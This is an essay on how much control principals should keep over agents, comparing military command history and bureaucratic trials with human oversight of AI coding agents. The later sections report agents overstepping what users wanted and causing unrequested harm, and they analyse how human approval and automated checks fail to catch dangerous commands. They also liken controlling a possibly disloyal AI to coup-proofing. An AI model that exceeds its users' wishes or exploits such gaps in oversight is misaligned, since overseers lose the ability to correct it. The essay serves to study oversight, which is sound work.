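Comparing an army with itself removes some of these differences. In the 1950s the Israeli army adopted German tactical doctrine, because a small country with enemies on several sides had to win quickly. It gave its brigades even more independence than the Germans had given theirs. *Beyond Auftragstaktik* (Lythgoe, 2020) describes how this worked in the Suez war of 1956, drawing on van Creveld's later book *Command in War*. The brigades fought almost separately, with little more than a mission and the commander's intent. They had mixed success and failed to support one another, and Israeli units often fired on each other.

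Moshe Dayan, the chief of staff, recorded the benefits and harms of this independence in his *Diary of the Sinai Campaign*. The head of Southern Command sent an armoured brigade into action a day earlier than Dayan had ordered, and the brigade found a way around a major Egyptian position. Ariel Sharon, then a brigade commander, had permission to send a patrol into the Mitla Pass, which the plan did not require him to take. He sent a much larger force, which was ambushed, and 38 Israelis died.

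After the war, Israeli commanders decided that the brigades had been too independent. In 1967, division commanders made sure brigades supported each other, and the level above coordinated the divisions. The army won in six days, but how tightly commanders controlled their troops varied between divisions. Israel Tal's division improvised as it advanced along the coast to El Arish, and its advance only vaguely resembled the plan. Sharon's division took the fortified position at Umm Qatef in a tightly controlled attack. Lythgoe credits both successes to commanders who adjusted their control to the situation.

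We can't tell how much the tighter coordination was worth by comparing 1956 with 1967, because a lot had changed besides command. Israel had spent eleven years training its army and building up its armoured forces, and it opened the 1967 war by destroying most of the Egyptian air force on the ground. Egypt's leaders had chosen senior officers partly for their loyalty, and its high command ordered a disorderly retreat on the second day. Dupuy thought that control of the air was at least as important as the quality of the ground forces, and he found support for this in the war of 1973, when Arab troops with good air defences fought much better.

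The failures of 1956 are more informative than the victory of 1967, because they can be traced directly to how the army was commanded. A brigade that doesn't know where its neighbour is may shoot at it, however well both understand their commander's intent. The model of the general and the halt line has only one general, so it leaves this problem out. Central control is not always the remedy. *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, 2008) showed that subordinates who can talk to each other may coordinate better than a superior could coordinate them, if their goals are close enough. The Israeli brigades shared a goal but had no reliable way to keep track of one another.

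### Sedan in 1940 and Kursk in 1943

Lythgoe shows how much detailed planning went into the German crossing of the Meuse at Sedan in May 1940, a battle that admirers of mission command like to cite. General Heinz Guderian's corps had planned and rehearsed the crossing long before the campaign. When the corps reached the river, his chief of staff and the divisions all issued detailed orders. The 1st Panzer Division's order included a timetable that coordinated its supporting fire.

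The crossing began on the afternoon of 13 May and went well only in the centre, where the 1st Panzer Division got several kilometres behind the French front. The French held up the divisions on both sides. That night the 1st Panzer's commander, Friedrich Kirchner, pushed further forward without orders because he knew Guderian wanted armoured units to keep going once they had broken through. By morning he held a narrow strip of ground with little more than an infantry brigade and no tanks, and French tanks were assembling to attack him.

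Guderian was forward with the division when the report of the French tanks came in. He hurried back to the river and had his staff rush tanks across. The German tanks reached a ridge near the village of Bulson just before the French did and repelled the attack from there. According to Robert Doughty's history of the battle, *The Breaking Point* (1990), the French were late partly because General Lafontaine, who was to lead the counterattack, spent part of the night trying to reach his corps headquarters for orders.

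Planning got Kirchner's division across the river. He then took ground on his own initiative, without orders, but this exposed the division to an attack that it might not have survived without Guderian's intervention. Lafontaine lost a night waiting for permission, which is the clearest example at Sedan of the harm such a delay can do, although French equipment, training and morale also contributed to the defeat.

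Both sides spent months preparing for the German attack at Kursk in July 1943. Hitler postponed the offensive for two months to wait for new tanks, and the Soviets used the time to dig in. Lythgoe says that decentralization and individual initiative mattered little against such a defence. Dupuy's figures complicate that judgment, because in eight days of fighting by one German corps, every 100 Germans inflicted 5.15 casualties a day, compared with 1.11 for every 100 Soviets. The Germans still lost, because the Soviets had an army group in reserve and the Germans had nothing comparable.

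If Dupuy's figures are even roughly right, the German troops were still fighting very effectively at Kursk. But skill at lower levels could not make up for Hitler's decision to attack a stronger enemy who was expecting it. German mission command let commanders choose how to carry out a task, but that freedom is worth less when the task itself is a mistake, and a corps commander had no right to call off the offensive.

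### The sceptics

Lythgoe, an American army officer who taught at the Army's staff college, disputes the belief that pushing decisions down as far as possible is always better, though he does not want to return to detailed command. He argues that a commander and her subordinates form a shared intent based on how they expect the battle to go. As events diverge from those expectations, units that are all faithful to the intent begin to act on different ideas of what it requires, so they need to update their shared understanding of the battle from time to time.

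He therefore proposes a repeating cycle. The commander explains her intent and coordinates the force with as little control as the situation allows. Her subordinates act on their own initiative and report what happened. She uses their reports to coordinate again, more tightly or more loosely. The least control possible may still be quite strict, for example when engineers, infantry and artillery have to break through a minefield together. Afterwards she should loosen control quickly.

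Lythgoe also thinks that commanders often tighten control simply because they don't know what will happen. He considers this a mistake, because that is when people on the spot most need freedom to react. A limit on a unit's advance does make sense if the unit is likely to be cut off and destroyed beyond a certain line. His point about uncertainty agrees with the economic model, in which delegation becomes more valuable as the principal's uncertainty grows. Lythgoe supports his cycle with a few well-chosen battles, but he doesn't test whether units that follow it do better than others.

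*The Trouble with Mission Command* (Hill and Niemi, 2017) disputes the claim, made in the Army's manual of the time, that military history pointed to the advantages of mission command. It cites successful armies that centralized control. Soldiers in a Macedonian phalanx or a Roman maniple (a block of roughly 120 men) could not make independent decisions without breaking the formation. In the decades around 1600, Maurice of Orange and Gustavus Adolphus drilled their infantry to act uniformly so that commanders could mass musket fire, and they often won decisively.

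The historian Polybius thought that Roman legions beat the phalanx partly because their soldiers could fight in small detachments and adapt to any ground. Control was tight within each maniple and looser between maniples. The Roman example therefore supports Hill and Niemi's more modest conclusion that both kinds of command have worked, and that the better one depends on the technology and the enemy.

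Hill and Niemi also object to the idea that faster decisions win. George Custer decided quickly at the Little Bighorn in 1876 and died with some 200 of his men. The Roman general Fabius wore Hannibal down by refusing to fight a decisive battle. Hill and Niemi want the decision to go to whoever understands the situation best and can still decide in time, who may be a battalion commander at the front or a staff officer far away. High political stakes and difficult, unfamiliar problems tend to move control up the chain of command, while bad communications, urgent decisions and many simultaneous operations move it down.

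Their test is sensible but hard to apply, because someone has to know beforehand who understands the situation best, and senior officers are likely to think they do. Hill and Niemi themselves warn that modern sensors and communications can make commanders feel all-knowing.

### Why better communications led to more control

Better communications have often made it harder for subordinates to act independently, even though they could also help subordinates learn more about the whole battle. Van Creveld describes American company commanders in Vietnam who fought on the ground while their battalion commander watched from a helicopter. The brigade commander circled above the battalion commander, and sometimes the division commander flew higher still. All of these superiors could speak to the company commander during the fight.

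Colonel Mark Boone reported a similar development in the Marine Corps Gazette (2021). During nearly two decades of counterinsurgency, American commanders had uninterrupted communications and live drone video. Boone writes that colonels began making decisions that belonged to captains, and that targeting slowed as requests went up the chain. He also attributes this to the great pressure on commanders to avoid civilian casualties, which made them want to approve strikes themselves.

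Some of this is rational. Subordinates far from headquarters used to keep their independence because a superior who knew little and heard it late had little to gain from interfering. Live pictures weaken the case for trusting a general, even if the general hasn't changed. In the economic model, if they halve the range of distances the commander has to consider, they also halve the bias she can tolerate in a general with full freedom, from about 0.29 to about 0.14.

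This calculation assumes that she understands what she sees and has time to look at it. A camera shows her where the vehicles are, which Hill and Niemi call situational awareness, but not why they are there or what to do about it, which they call understanding. It also doesn't give her more time. Lythgoe notes that technology has led headquarters to demand enormous amounts of information, which lower commanders have to spend their time supplying. Subordinates who expect an intervention at any moment may also stop preparing decisions of their own, as in Aghion and Tirole's model.

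Boone and Lythgoe write from professional experience, and neither measures how many battles or lives were lost because of the extra control. In counterinsurgency, some of the delays may have prevented strikes on the wrong people. Their accounts are stronger evidence that control moved to higher levels of command than that this shift went too far.

### A randomized trial with procurement officers

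No army has gone to war with its brigades randomly assigned to tight or loose control, but governments have come closer to such an experiment in their offices. *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (Bandiera, Best and colleagues, 2021) describes a trial that the researchers ran with the government of Punjab, Pakistan, involving about 600 procurement officers in 26 districts. The officers buy ordinary supplies such as paper and printer ink for public offices. Government accountants normally have to approve a purchase before the money is paid out, and they can delay payment by asking for more documents.

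The researchers randomly divided the officers into four groups. One group got more autonomy, with a cash balance of 100,000 rupees (then about $1,000) that they could spend without prior approval and a fixed list of the documents that the accountants could demand. Another group could earn bonuses for buying well. A third got both the autonomy and the chance to earn bonuses, and the fourth carried on as before. Because the groups were random, differences in talent or honesty between the officers are unlikely to explain the results.

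Autonomy alone reduced the prices that officers paid by 9%, with no loss of quality. The savings were larger where accountants tended to delay approvals until the end of the financial year. Bonuses had little effect overall. They worked only where accountants did not cause such delays, because officers who can't get a purchase approved can do little with a stronger incentive to find a bargain.

This is the best causal evidence that control can cost more than it saves, and it shows that the cost depends on who exercises control. The loss came partly from the procurement officers and partly from supervisors whose delays did not serve the government either. The economic model of the general and the halt line leaves out the problem with supervisors because it assumes that the commander always wants the right result.

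The trial tested a mild form of freedom. Officers had a spending limit, they bought goods whose prices are easy to compare, and a bad purchase wasted only a little money. The case for freedom is strongest here, because even a somewhat biased agent can do only moderate harm. A 9% saving on stationery doesn't show whether to drop approvals for air strikes, where the main reason for control is to prevent rare disasters.

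Rasul and Rogger (2018), in *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery*, studied larger and more varied work in the Nigerian civil service. They combined engineers' independent assessments of about 4,700 public projects with a survey of how the responsible organisations managed their staff. Project completion rates were 18% higher where officials had one standard deviation more autonomy, and 14% lower where organisations relied one standard deviation more on incentives and monitoring.

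Rasul and Rogger did not assign autonomy at random, so these findings are correlations. Governments may leave their best organisations alone and watch the failing ones closely, which would produce the same pattern even if monitoring did no harm. Rasul, Rogger and Williams (2021) found a similar pattern across more than 3,600 tasks in 45 organisations in Ghana. They concluded that officials most need discretion when nobody can define the work well enough in advance to monitor it against fixed targets.

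## What human control costs AI agents today

Researchers in Punjab could measure the cost of approvals because they removed them for some officers at random. Companies that use AI agents have mostly loosened control gradually, while the agents, the tasks and people's habits were also changing, so the effect of control is harder to isolate. Their records still show work waiting for approval and reviewers with more than they can check. Experiments also show that quality falls when people overrule decisions better than their own. Nearly all the measurements come from programming, where agents do much of the work and every change leaves a record.

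### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output with AI within a year. The chief measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that somebody normally reviews before accepting. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work.

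The company's pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier number, but the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The company coped mainly by giving up some human review.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| a human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
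| human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| a review by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |

Combining these shares with the growth in volume shows that the number of pull requests that got a written comment rose about 1.7 times, hardly more than the number of reviewers did. The median reviewer commented on about three a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed capacity for careful review, and most of the extra work didn't get it.

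A study by He and colleagues compared AI-written pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-written ones also took longer to review, with about 20% more time between the first human review and acceptance. They drew about 9% more comments but went through no more rounds of revision, which suggests that the extra time was spent waiting rather than making more repairs. But the comparison wasn't randomized, and AI-written changes may be more complicated in ways that their size doesn't show.

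The lighter review did no visible damage. The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps human reviewers had been catching little that the AI tools missed, and the company hadn't needed the extra control. Or the lighter review may have done damage that these measures don't capture, such as security holes and code that will be hard to maintain in two years.

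These figures don't measure how much output the company lost because of human control. All developers moved to the lighter review at about the same time, so no group stayed under the old rules for comparison. If the company had insisted on human review of 89% of pull requests, it would probably have accepted fewer, but the data don't show how many.

### From written code to released software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found the same loss on a much larger scale in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who took up an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because many programmers who seem not to use AI use it privately.

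Developers who adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. They saved 2.8 times as many sets of changes, which is the 180% increase in coding activity that people usually quote from this research. But they worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and published only 1.3 times as many releases, or finished versions that users can install.

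Demirer and colleagues explain the decline with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the stage before with human effort. How well one can replace the other depends on a number called the elasticity of substitution. A value of 0 means that more of one is useless without more of the other, as in the approval arithmetic of Amdahl's law, and higher values mean that they replace each other more easily. They estimate 0.25. For a stage that gives both inputs equal weight, the formula is

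output = (½·A⁻³ + ½·H⁻³)^(−1/3),

where A is what comes in from the AI and H is human effort, and both start at 1. If A doubles, output rises by 21%. If A grows without limit, output rises by only 26%. After several stages like this, a flood of code becomes a modest number of extra releases.

Only part of the gap between 180% and 30% is due to human control. Some of the human effort in the model is review, which is a form of control. The rest includes deciding what is worth building and preparing it for launch, which somebody would have to do even if nobody checked the agents. More releases also wouldn't necessarily be worth much. More new apps have appeared in the big app stores since mid-2025, but people's total use of new apps in the three months after launch has not increased.

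A figure from Google DeepMind has the same problem. According to Decrypt's article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), about 88% of the laboratory's code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Steering includes telling the agent what the work is for, which mission command also requires, and the human may have contributed something the AI could not do. The percentage shows only how often people took part. To measure how much was lost through human control, DeepMind would have to let the same agents attempt the same changes without people.

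### When people overrule a better judge

Researchers have studied the loss of quality for longer, mostly with AI systems that only gave advice. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. It tended to beat both when the people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The losses were mostly in decision-making, and results were more promising for tasks such as writing. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. People did much better with the AI's help, but not as well as the AI alone, because they were free to overrule it.

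The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and the systems in them are long obsolete, but the reason for the losses still applies. When there are only two possible answers, a supervisor who overrules the AI improves the result only if the AI is wrong in more than half of the cases she picks. If the AI is wrong 27% of the time, she has to find cases where its error rate is about twice the average. If it is wrong 1% of the time, the rate in those cases has to be fifty times the average. Someone who overrules such an AI at random corrects one mistake for every 99 she makes. So a supervisor doesn't need to be better than the AI overall, but she does need to recognise its mistakes, which takes more skill the rarer they are.

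### How people supervise coding agents

People rarely overrule today's agents. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask by default for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests, and the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97%. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users had at some point either switched them off or told the program to stop asking about a type of command.

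Users treat plans differently from single commands. They reject 39% of the plans an agent presents for approval. Like a brief-back, a plan shows what the agent has understood and where the work is heading, which makes it easier to judge than a single command. Users also have to read far fewer plans than commands.

In a study published in February 2026, Anthropic found that people supervise agents differently as they gain experience. According to the summary on jc-aiwiki, an online wiki about AI, users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 or more did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times.

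The two trends are consistent if experienced users stop approving each step and watch for problems instead. This resembles command by negation, in which a subordinate announces an action and goes ahead unless the commander forbids it. It avoids most of the waiting for approval, but the supervisor has to notice problems in time to intervene.

There are also more ordinary explanations. The Greek Courier's repost of the study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), includes Anthropic's caution that manual approval was the default setting, so some people may have taken a while to change it. People who stayed for 750 sessions may also have been more trusting, or more skilled, from the start.

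The study also found that the longest stretches of independent work, the top one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, while the median stayed at about 45 seconds. The growth was smooth, with no jumps when Anthropic released new models. Anthropic concluded that people were giving agents less freedom than they could handle. That is plausible, but how long an agent works alone doesn't show how well it would have done with more freedom.

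People who use agents for other work also want control over some actions more than others. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science students give five everyday tasks to an agent called OpenClaw. The students most wanted to approve the agent's actions when it wrote and sent an email to a professor (4.65 on a scale from 1 to 5). They worried less when it checked whether a graded assignment was ready to submit, although the stakes were higher, because they could inspect the result themselves. Some regretted that the agent had acted without showing them first, even when they rated the result a success. The sample is small, and the study measured what students wanted, which may differ from what would have protected them. But their wishes match the engineer's decision to keep the switch of the live website for herself.

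### Reviewers who approve more and comment less

Reviewers can develop a habit of approving changes within months. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI-written code for public software projects in 2025. Reviewers approved 27.9% of changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. Comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The typical wait for a review rose from 3.9 hours in the first half of a reviewer's record to 13.5 hours in the second.

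Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so general leniency doesn't explain the change. A follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), also found a rise in approval of AI-written code, but no clear trend for human-written code.

Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that reviewers got used to AI-written code as their workload grew and inspected it less. Their main evidence is the fall in comments, but people usually comment more on code they send back than on code they accept, so a rise in approvals would reduce comments even if reviewers read every line as carefully as before. The agents were also updated during 2025, and if their code improved, reviewers were right to approve more of it. Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality, so they could not tell whether approvals rose because the agents improved or because reviewers became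 less careful.

### Whether routine approval is control

An approval rate of 97% also doesn't show whether people review requests carefully. If 97 requests in 100 are harmless, a perfectly careful reviewer approves 97. Testing whether approval works as control requires slipping in a request that should be refused.

Anthropic tested whether people would refuse a dangerous permission request from an AI agent. The 1,053 paid professional testers worked on programming tasks in a practice environment. Partway through the session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not what it measured. Only 143, or 13.6%, refused the command. They refused about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check, in which a second AI model judges each action, blocked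 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

Routine approval therefore gives people very little control. If one request in a thousand is dangerous and people catch 13.6% of those, they have to answer about 7,400 requests for each dangerous one they catch, which takes about ten hours at five seconds a request. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the user has the formal authority and the agent has nearly all the real authority. Rejecting 39% of plans looks much more like real authority, although nobody has shown that the rejections improved the work.

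The test also shows how much depends on whether a person can overrule the automated check. The check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, testers blocked 6 that the check allowed, and both blocked another 137. If either the person or the check could stop a command, they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053. If the person could release commands the check had blocked, and the testers had made the same decisions, only 143 would have been stopped. This is an extreme case of the old result about overruling a better judge. In practice, a warning from the check would probably make many people look again, so they would release fewer than 800.

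Anthropic sells Claude Code and wanted to make the automated check its default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose, which probably made them careless. The comparison also counts only the dangers each side missed, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

In an evaluation described in Anthropic's earlier article, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's own employees' agents. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. Anthropic wrote that switching to the check was "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully, but the testers suggest that few people stay that careful for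 long.

The same evaluation provides a rare measurement of how much stricter control interferes with ordinary work. The check uses a quick filter that errs on the side of blocking, then a slower one that reconsiders whatever the first has flagged. Used alone, the quick filter would miss only 6.6% of overeager actions, but it would wrongly block 8.5% of ordinary ones. If 10 of every 10,000 actions were overeager, the quick filter alone would catch about one more of them than the two stages together, but it would block about 849 ordinary actions instead of about 40.

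Whether 800 false alarms are acceptable depends on the danger. They may be justified to save a customer database if each one only makes the agent find another way to do its work, but they are too many if each one wakes an engineer. With only 52 real cases, the difference between missing 6.6% and missing 17% is uncertain.

### Groups of AI agents with and without a commander

A principal can also leave the supervising to another AI agent, which reads much faster than she does. This removes most of the waiting, but it doesn't settle how much to coordinate from the centre, which the Israeli brigades and their headquarters disagreed about.

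Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared five arrangements of AI agents in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. In the simplest, one agent did the whole task. In independent groups, several agents worked without contact, and the system joined their answers without comparing them. Centralized groups had a lead agent that divided the task, checked the parts and combined them. Decentralized groups debated as equals, and hybrid groups had a lead agent but also let the others talk among themselves. The revised version covers 260 combinations of models, tasks and arrangements, all with the same tools and total computing budget.

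The table gives the success rate of a single agent and how much it changed, in relative terms, under two of the group arrangements.

| Task | Single agent | Centralized group | Independent group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | 0% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −1% | −11% |
| Repairing software | 52% | −3% | −15% |
| Command-line work | 34% | −19% | +2% |
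| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 57% | −50% | −70% |

Financial analysis gained because the work can be split up. One agent can read the news about a merger while another goes through the company's filings and a third looks at its operations, and the lead agent then combines their findings. Crafting an object in the game Minecraft means looking up the recipe, moving the materials and making the object, in that order. Centralized groups gave these steps to different agents, who used their limited budget on messages about a job that one agent could finish in three moves.

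Decentralized groups, in which agents debate as equals, did better than centralized ones in web research, where they improved on the single agent by 9%, and in office tasks, where they improved on it by 6%. In financial analysis their gain was 75%, close to that of the centralized groups. Averaged over all tasks, however, both kinds of group performed about as well as single agents. Single agents succeeded in 46.6% of cases, centralized groups in 46.3% and decentralized groups in 47.7%. Only the independent groups were clearly worse, at 37.0%.

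The best-supported finding is that groups of agents help less when a single agent is already good. When a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time, adding agents usually made results worse. The other patterns are less certain, partly because there were only six kinds of task, and the two on software repair and command-line work used just 20 examples each.

Kim and colleagues also used the text that agents produced while working to estimate how much extra work came from failures of coordination. By this measure, errors grew to 17.2 times the single-agent level in independent groups, 7.8 times in decentralized ones and 4.4 times in centralized ones. The measure doesn't count wrong results, so these gaps are weaker evidence for having a commander than they look. Independent groups failed at 63.0% of their tasks and single agents at 53.4%, a ratio of about 1.2. Centralized groups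 failed almost exactly as often as single agents, so a lead agent does catch mistakes that independent groups let through, but only enough to match an agent working alone.

A smaller experiment by Kim and colleagues is relevant to commanders who are less able than their subordinates. It tested centralized groups of strong and weak models on web research. With models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, strong subordinates under a weak lead did better than weak subordinates under a strong one. With Anthropic's models, the group with a weak lead and strong subordinates even beat an all-strong group, by 42% to 32%. With OpenAI's and Google's models, mixed groups did worse than all-strong ones. Ability seems to matter more in the subordinates than in the lead, at least in a search for facts where a good answer is fairly easy to recognise.

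The strongest models in these experiments were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) partly supports the experiments' results. It found that groups building applications used text most efficiently at about eight agents. In larger groups, each agent used more text to do its share. The finding doesn't show whether larger groups built better software.

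The limit on size may come from how the agents communicate. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) tested groups of Qwen3.5-9B, a newer but small model. Ordinary groups again gained little or got worse as they grew, which the paper attributes to agents having to read more and more messages from each other. In the paper's own design, agents have no assigned jobs. They post their findings in a shared store and build on what others have posted. The Israeli brigades of 1956 had nothing like this store. Performance kept improving up to 128 agents, and an agent that failed at every step did little harm because no other agent was waiting for it.

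If the 45% threshold holds for the models of late 2026, many tasks that needed a group of agents in 2025 no longer need one. Kim and colleagues tested their predictions on newer models only in web research, where the predictions were fairly accurate.

### The missing experiment

To measure the drawbacks of human control, researchers would have to give the same agents the same tasks under several levels of control and record both output and harm. Kim and colleagues kept the agents and tasks constant, but they varied the command structure among machines instead of the level of human control, and they did not score harm. The study by He and colleagues recorded output, but control, agents and tasks all changed together.

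Anthropic's production data come closest, since they cover both productivity and harm. Among business customers who adopted the automated check, its users submitted about 25% more pull requests. In sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. The looser arrangement was thus associated with higher productivity and less harm, but it may not have caused either difference, because users chose their own arrangement. The keenest programmers may have switched first, and people working on fragile systems may have kept manual approval because they had more to lose. The harm figures also leave out every session that the safety systems failed to flag.

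A proper trial would assign the level of control at random. Some supervisors would approve every action, some would approve only the plan, some would rely on an automated check, and some would set limits in advance and review the result at the end. Another group of agents would work unsupervised in a copy of the system where they could do no real damage. The tasks would include surprises, like the engineer's unreadable birth dates, and opportunities for serious harm.

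Comparing output under different levels of control would be easy, but comparing harm would take far more data. If serious harm occurs in 1% of tasks under one level and 0.5% under another, a trial needs about 4,700 tasks at each level to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An army could never fight the same battle that often, but a company can start an identical agent from an identical state as many times as it can pay for. It can't copy the supervisors, though, and it would have to keep them working long enough to get bored, because the testers who had already answered 50 requests missed about 95% of the dangerous commands.

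## Weakening an army to keep it loyal

If the engineer worries only that her agent will make mistakes, she should want a more capable agent, because it would make fewer of them. If she worries that it might turn against her, she may have a reason to keep it weak, because a more capable agent could do more damage and hide it better. She might respond to either worry by approving every step, but as the agent improves, her approval becomes less necessary for preventing mistakes and more necessary for preventing disloyalty.

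The general in the economic model is biased but still fights the enemy, whereas a disloyal general marches on the capital. A coup is a seizure of power by a small group of armed insiders, and political scientists call measures that make one harder "coup-proofing". Rulers who fear a coup have often accepted a weaker army in exchange for a safer one. They are the closest historical case of principals who sacrifice performance to control a capable agent that might turn on them.

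### Four practices

Talmadge (2016), in *Different Threats, Different Militaries*, describes what such rulers do in four areas.

| Area | What a fearful ruler does | Why a coup gets harder | Why the army fights worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion | Promotes loyal officers and removes those who win battles | Troops would follow a successful officer | The best commanders are gone |
| Training | Restricts exercises, especially large ones near the capital | Plotters have no pretext for moving armed units | Units first attempt difficult operations in battle |
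| Command | Decides even small matters himself, splits the chain of command and rotates officers | No officer controls enough troops | Units wait for orders and can't coordinate |
| Information | Stops officers from conferring and plants informers | Plotters can't find each other | Units don't warn each other, and bad news doesn't reach the top |

Each practice removes something an army needs for both a coup and a war. Seizing a palace and launching a counterattack both take able officers, trained troops, freedom to move without asking headquarters, and fast communication between units. Mission command depends on the same things, so a ruler who adopts all four practices ends up with detailed command, whatever his army's official doctrine.

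Talmadge thinks rulers usually guard against coups before other dangers because coups happen so fast. A ruler tends to have some time to correct his mistakes in a provincial revolt or a distant border war, but he rarely does if he underestimates a coup.

### North and South Vietnam

Talmadge compared the armies of North and South Vietnam from 1954 to 1975 because the two countries shared most of the traits that usually explain how well an army fights. Both were poor, rural, authoritarian states that had just emerged from French rule, and politicians in both constantly intervened in military affairs. The South also had more to lose and received enormous American aid.

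South Vietnam's rulers had good reason to fear their officers. In 1954 the chief of the general staff boasted that he could start a coup with a telephone call. Soldiers attempted a coup in 1960, two pilots bombed the presidential palace in 1962, and officers overthrew and killed President Ngo Dinh Diem in November 1963.

Their precautions covered all four areas. The head of the American advisory mission noted in 1957 that the army was transferring efficient officers to other duties. Former general Tran Van Don said that a later president, Nguyen Van Thieu, kept good men out of leading positions because he feared they would overthrow him. Diem bypassed the general staff and sent orders straight to corps and division commanders. The airborne troops, marines and rangers each had their own chain of command so that the president could turn to one force if another rebelled. A secret party of Diem's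 supporters had so many informers on senior staffs that some generals hesitated to plan operations with their own officers.

South Vietnam was at war in the first half of 1969, yet 66% of its manoeuvre battalions did no training, and only 4% trained for a month or more. Fear of a coup may not fully explain this. When the Americans proposed a six-week refresher course in 1966, most commanders found excuses to avoid it, which looks like neglect as much as policy.

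North Vietnam had no history of coups, and many of its leaders held high posts in both the party and the army. It still watched its soldiers closely. Even small units had a political officer, but he was subordinate to the commander in combat. The army promoted officers mainly for their skill, trained units of all sizes and let them communicate freely. After operations, soldiers met to criticise their own performance. Political control in the North was as extensive as in the South, but its methods left the army able to fight.

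The South treated one unit differently. The 1st Division was stationed near the northern border, where the enemy was strong and the troops were too far from Saigon to be much use in a coup. Its commander, Ngo Quang Truong, was a skilled officer with no interest in politics. He chose battalion commanders for their records and held regular, realistic exercises. Talmadge (2011) writes in *Explaining Military Effectiveness* that the division's performance was hard to distinguish from that of North Vietnamese units at Hue in 1968, in Laos in 1971 and against the North's 1972 offensive. But the division fought no better than the rest of the army in the final defeat of 1975, which Talmadge considers probably the strongest evidence against her theory.

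The 1st Division shows that Southern soldiers could fight well, but not how much of the difference came from coup-proofing. The government did not pick the division at random, and Truong was unusual because he was very able and had proved his loyalty by putting down a protest movement that earlier commanders in the area had supported. The comparison between the two countries has a similar weakness. The North had a strong party, a claim to have won independence and an army with experience of fighting the French. These advantages made a coup less likely and probably also made the soldiers fight better.

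### Iraq during and after the war with Iran

Iraq allows a comparison within one country under one ruler. When Saddam Hussein invaded Iran in 1980, his army had little training, a chain of command that was both centralized and divided, and an intelligence service that spied on its officers. It performed badly for years. *Leader Survival Strategies and the Onset of Civil Conflict* (Powell, 2017) describes how Saddam reversed "virtually all" of his coup-proofing in 1986, when Iranian troops had come within about 100 kilometres of Baghdad. By then, losing the war threatened his rule at least as much as his own officers did.

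The change was largest in the Republican Guard, which Saddam had built to protect the regime from the regular army. *Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan, 1999) reports that the Guard grew from one brigade in 1980 to about seven by 1986. After a meeting of Iraq's leaders in March 1987, it expanded to 28 brigades. It had recruited heavily from Saddam's home town of Tikrit, but now it drafted college students and took competent officers and soldiers from the rest of the army. In 1988 a quick series of Iraqi offensives ended the war.

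*The Puzzle of Personalist Performance* (Talmadge, 2013) traces the improvement to changes in promotion, training, command and information handling. After the war, Saddam's view of the threats he faced changed again, he returned to the old practices, and Iraqi forces fought badly in 1991 and 2003.

This is better evidence than the Vietnamese comparison because the country and the ruler stayed the same, but several other things changed. The Guard took many of its best men from other units, so some of its improvement came from weakening the regular army. Those at the March 1987 meeting also decided to step up Iraq's gas attacks and its attacks on tankers. In 1991 and 2003, Iraq fought the United States, which would have beaten even a much better army.

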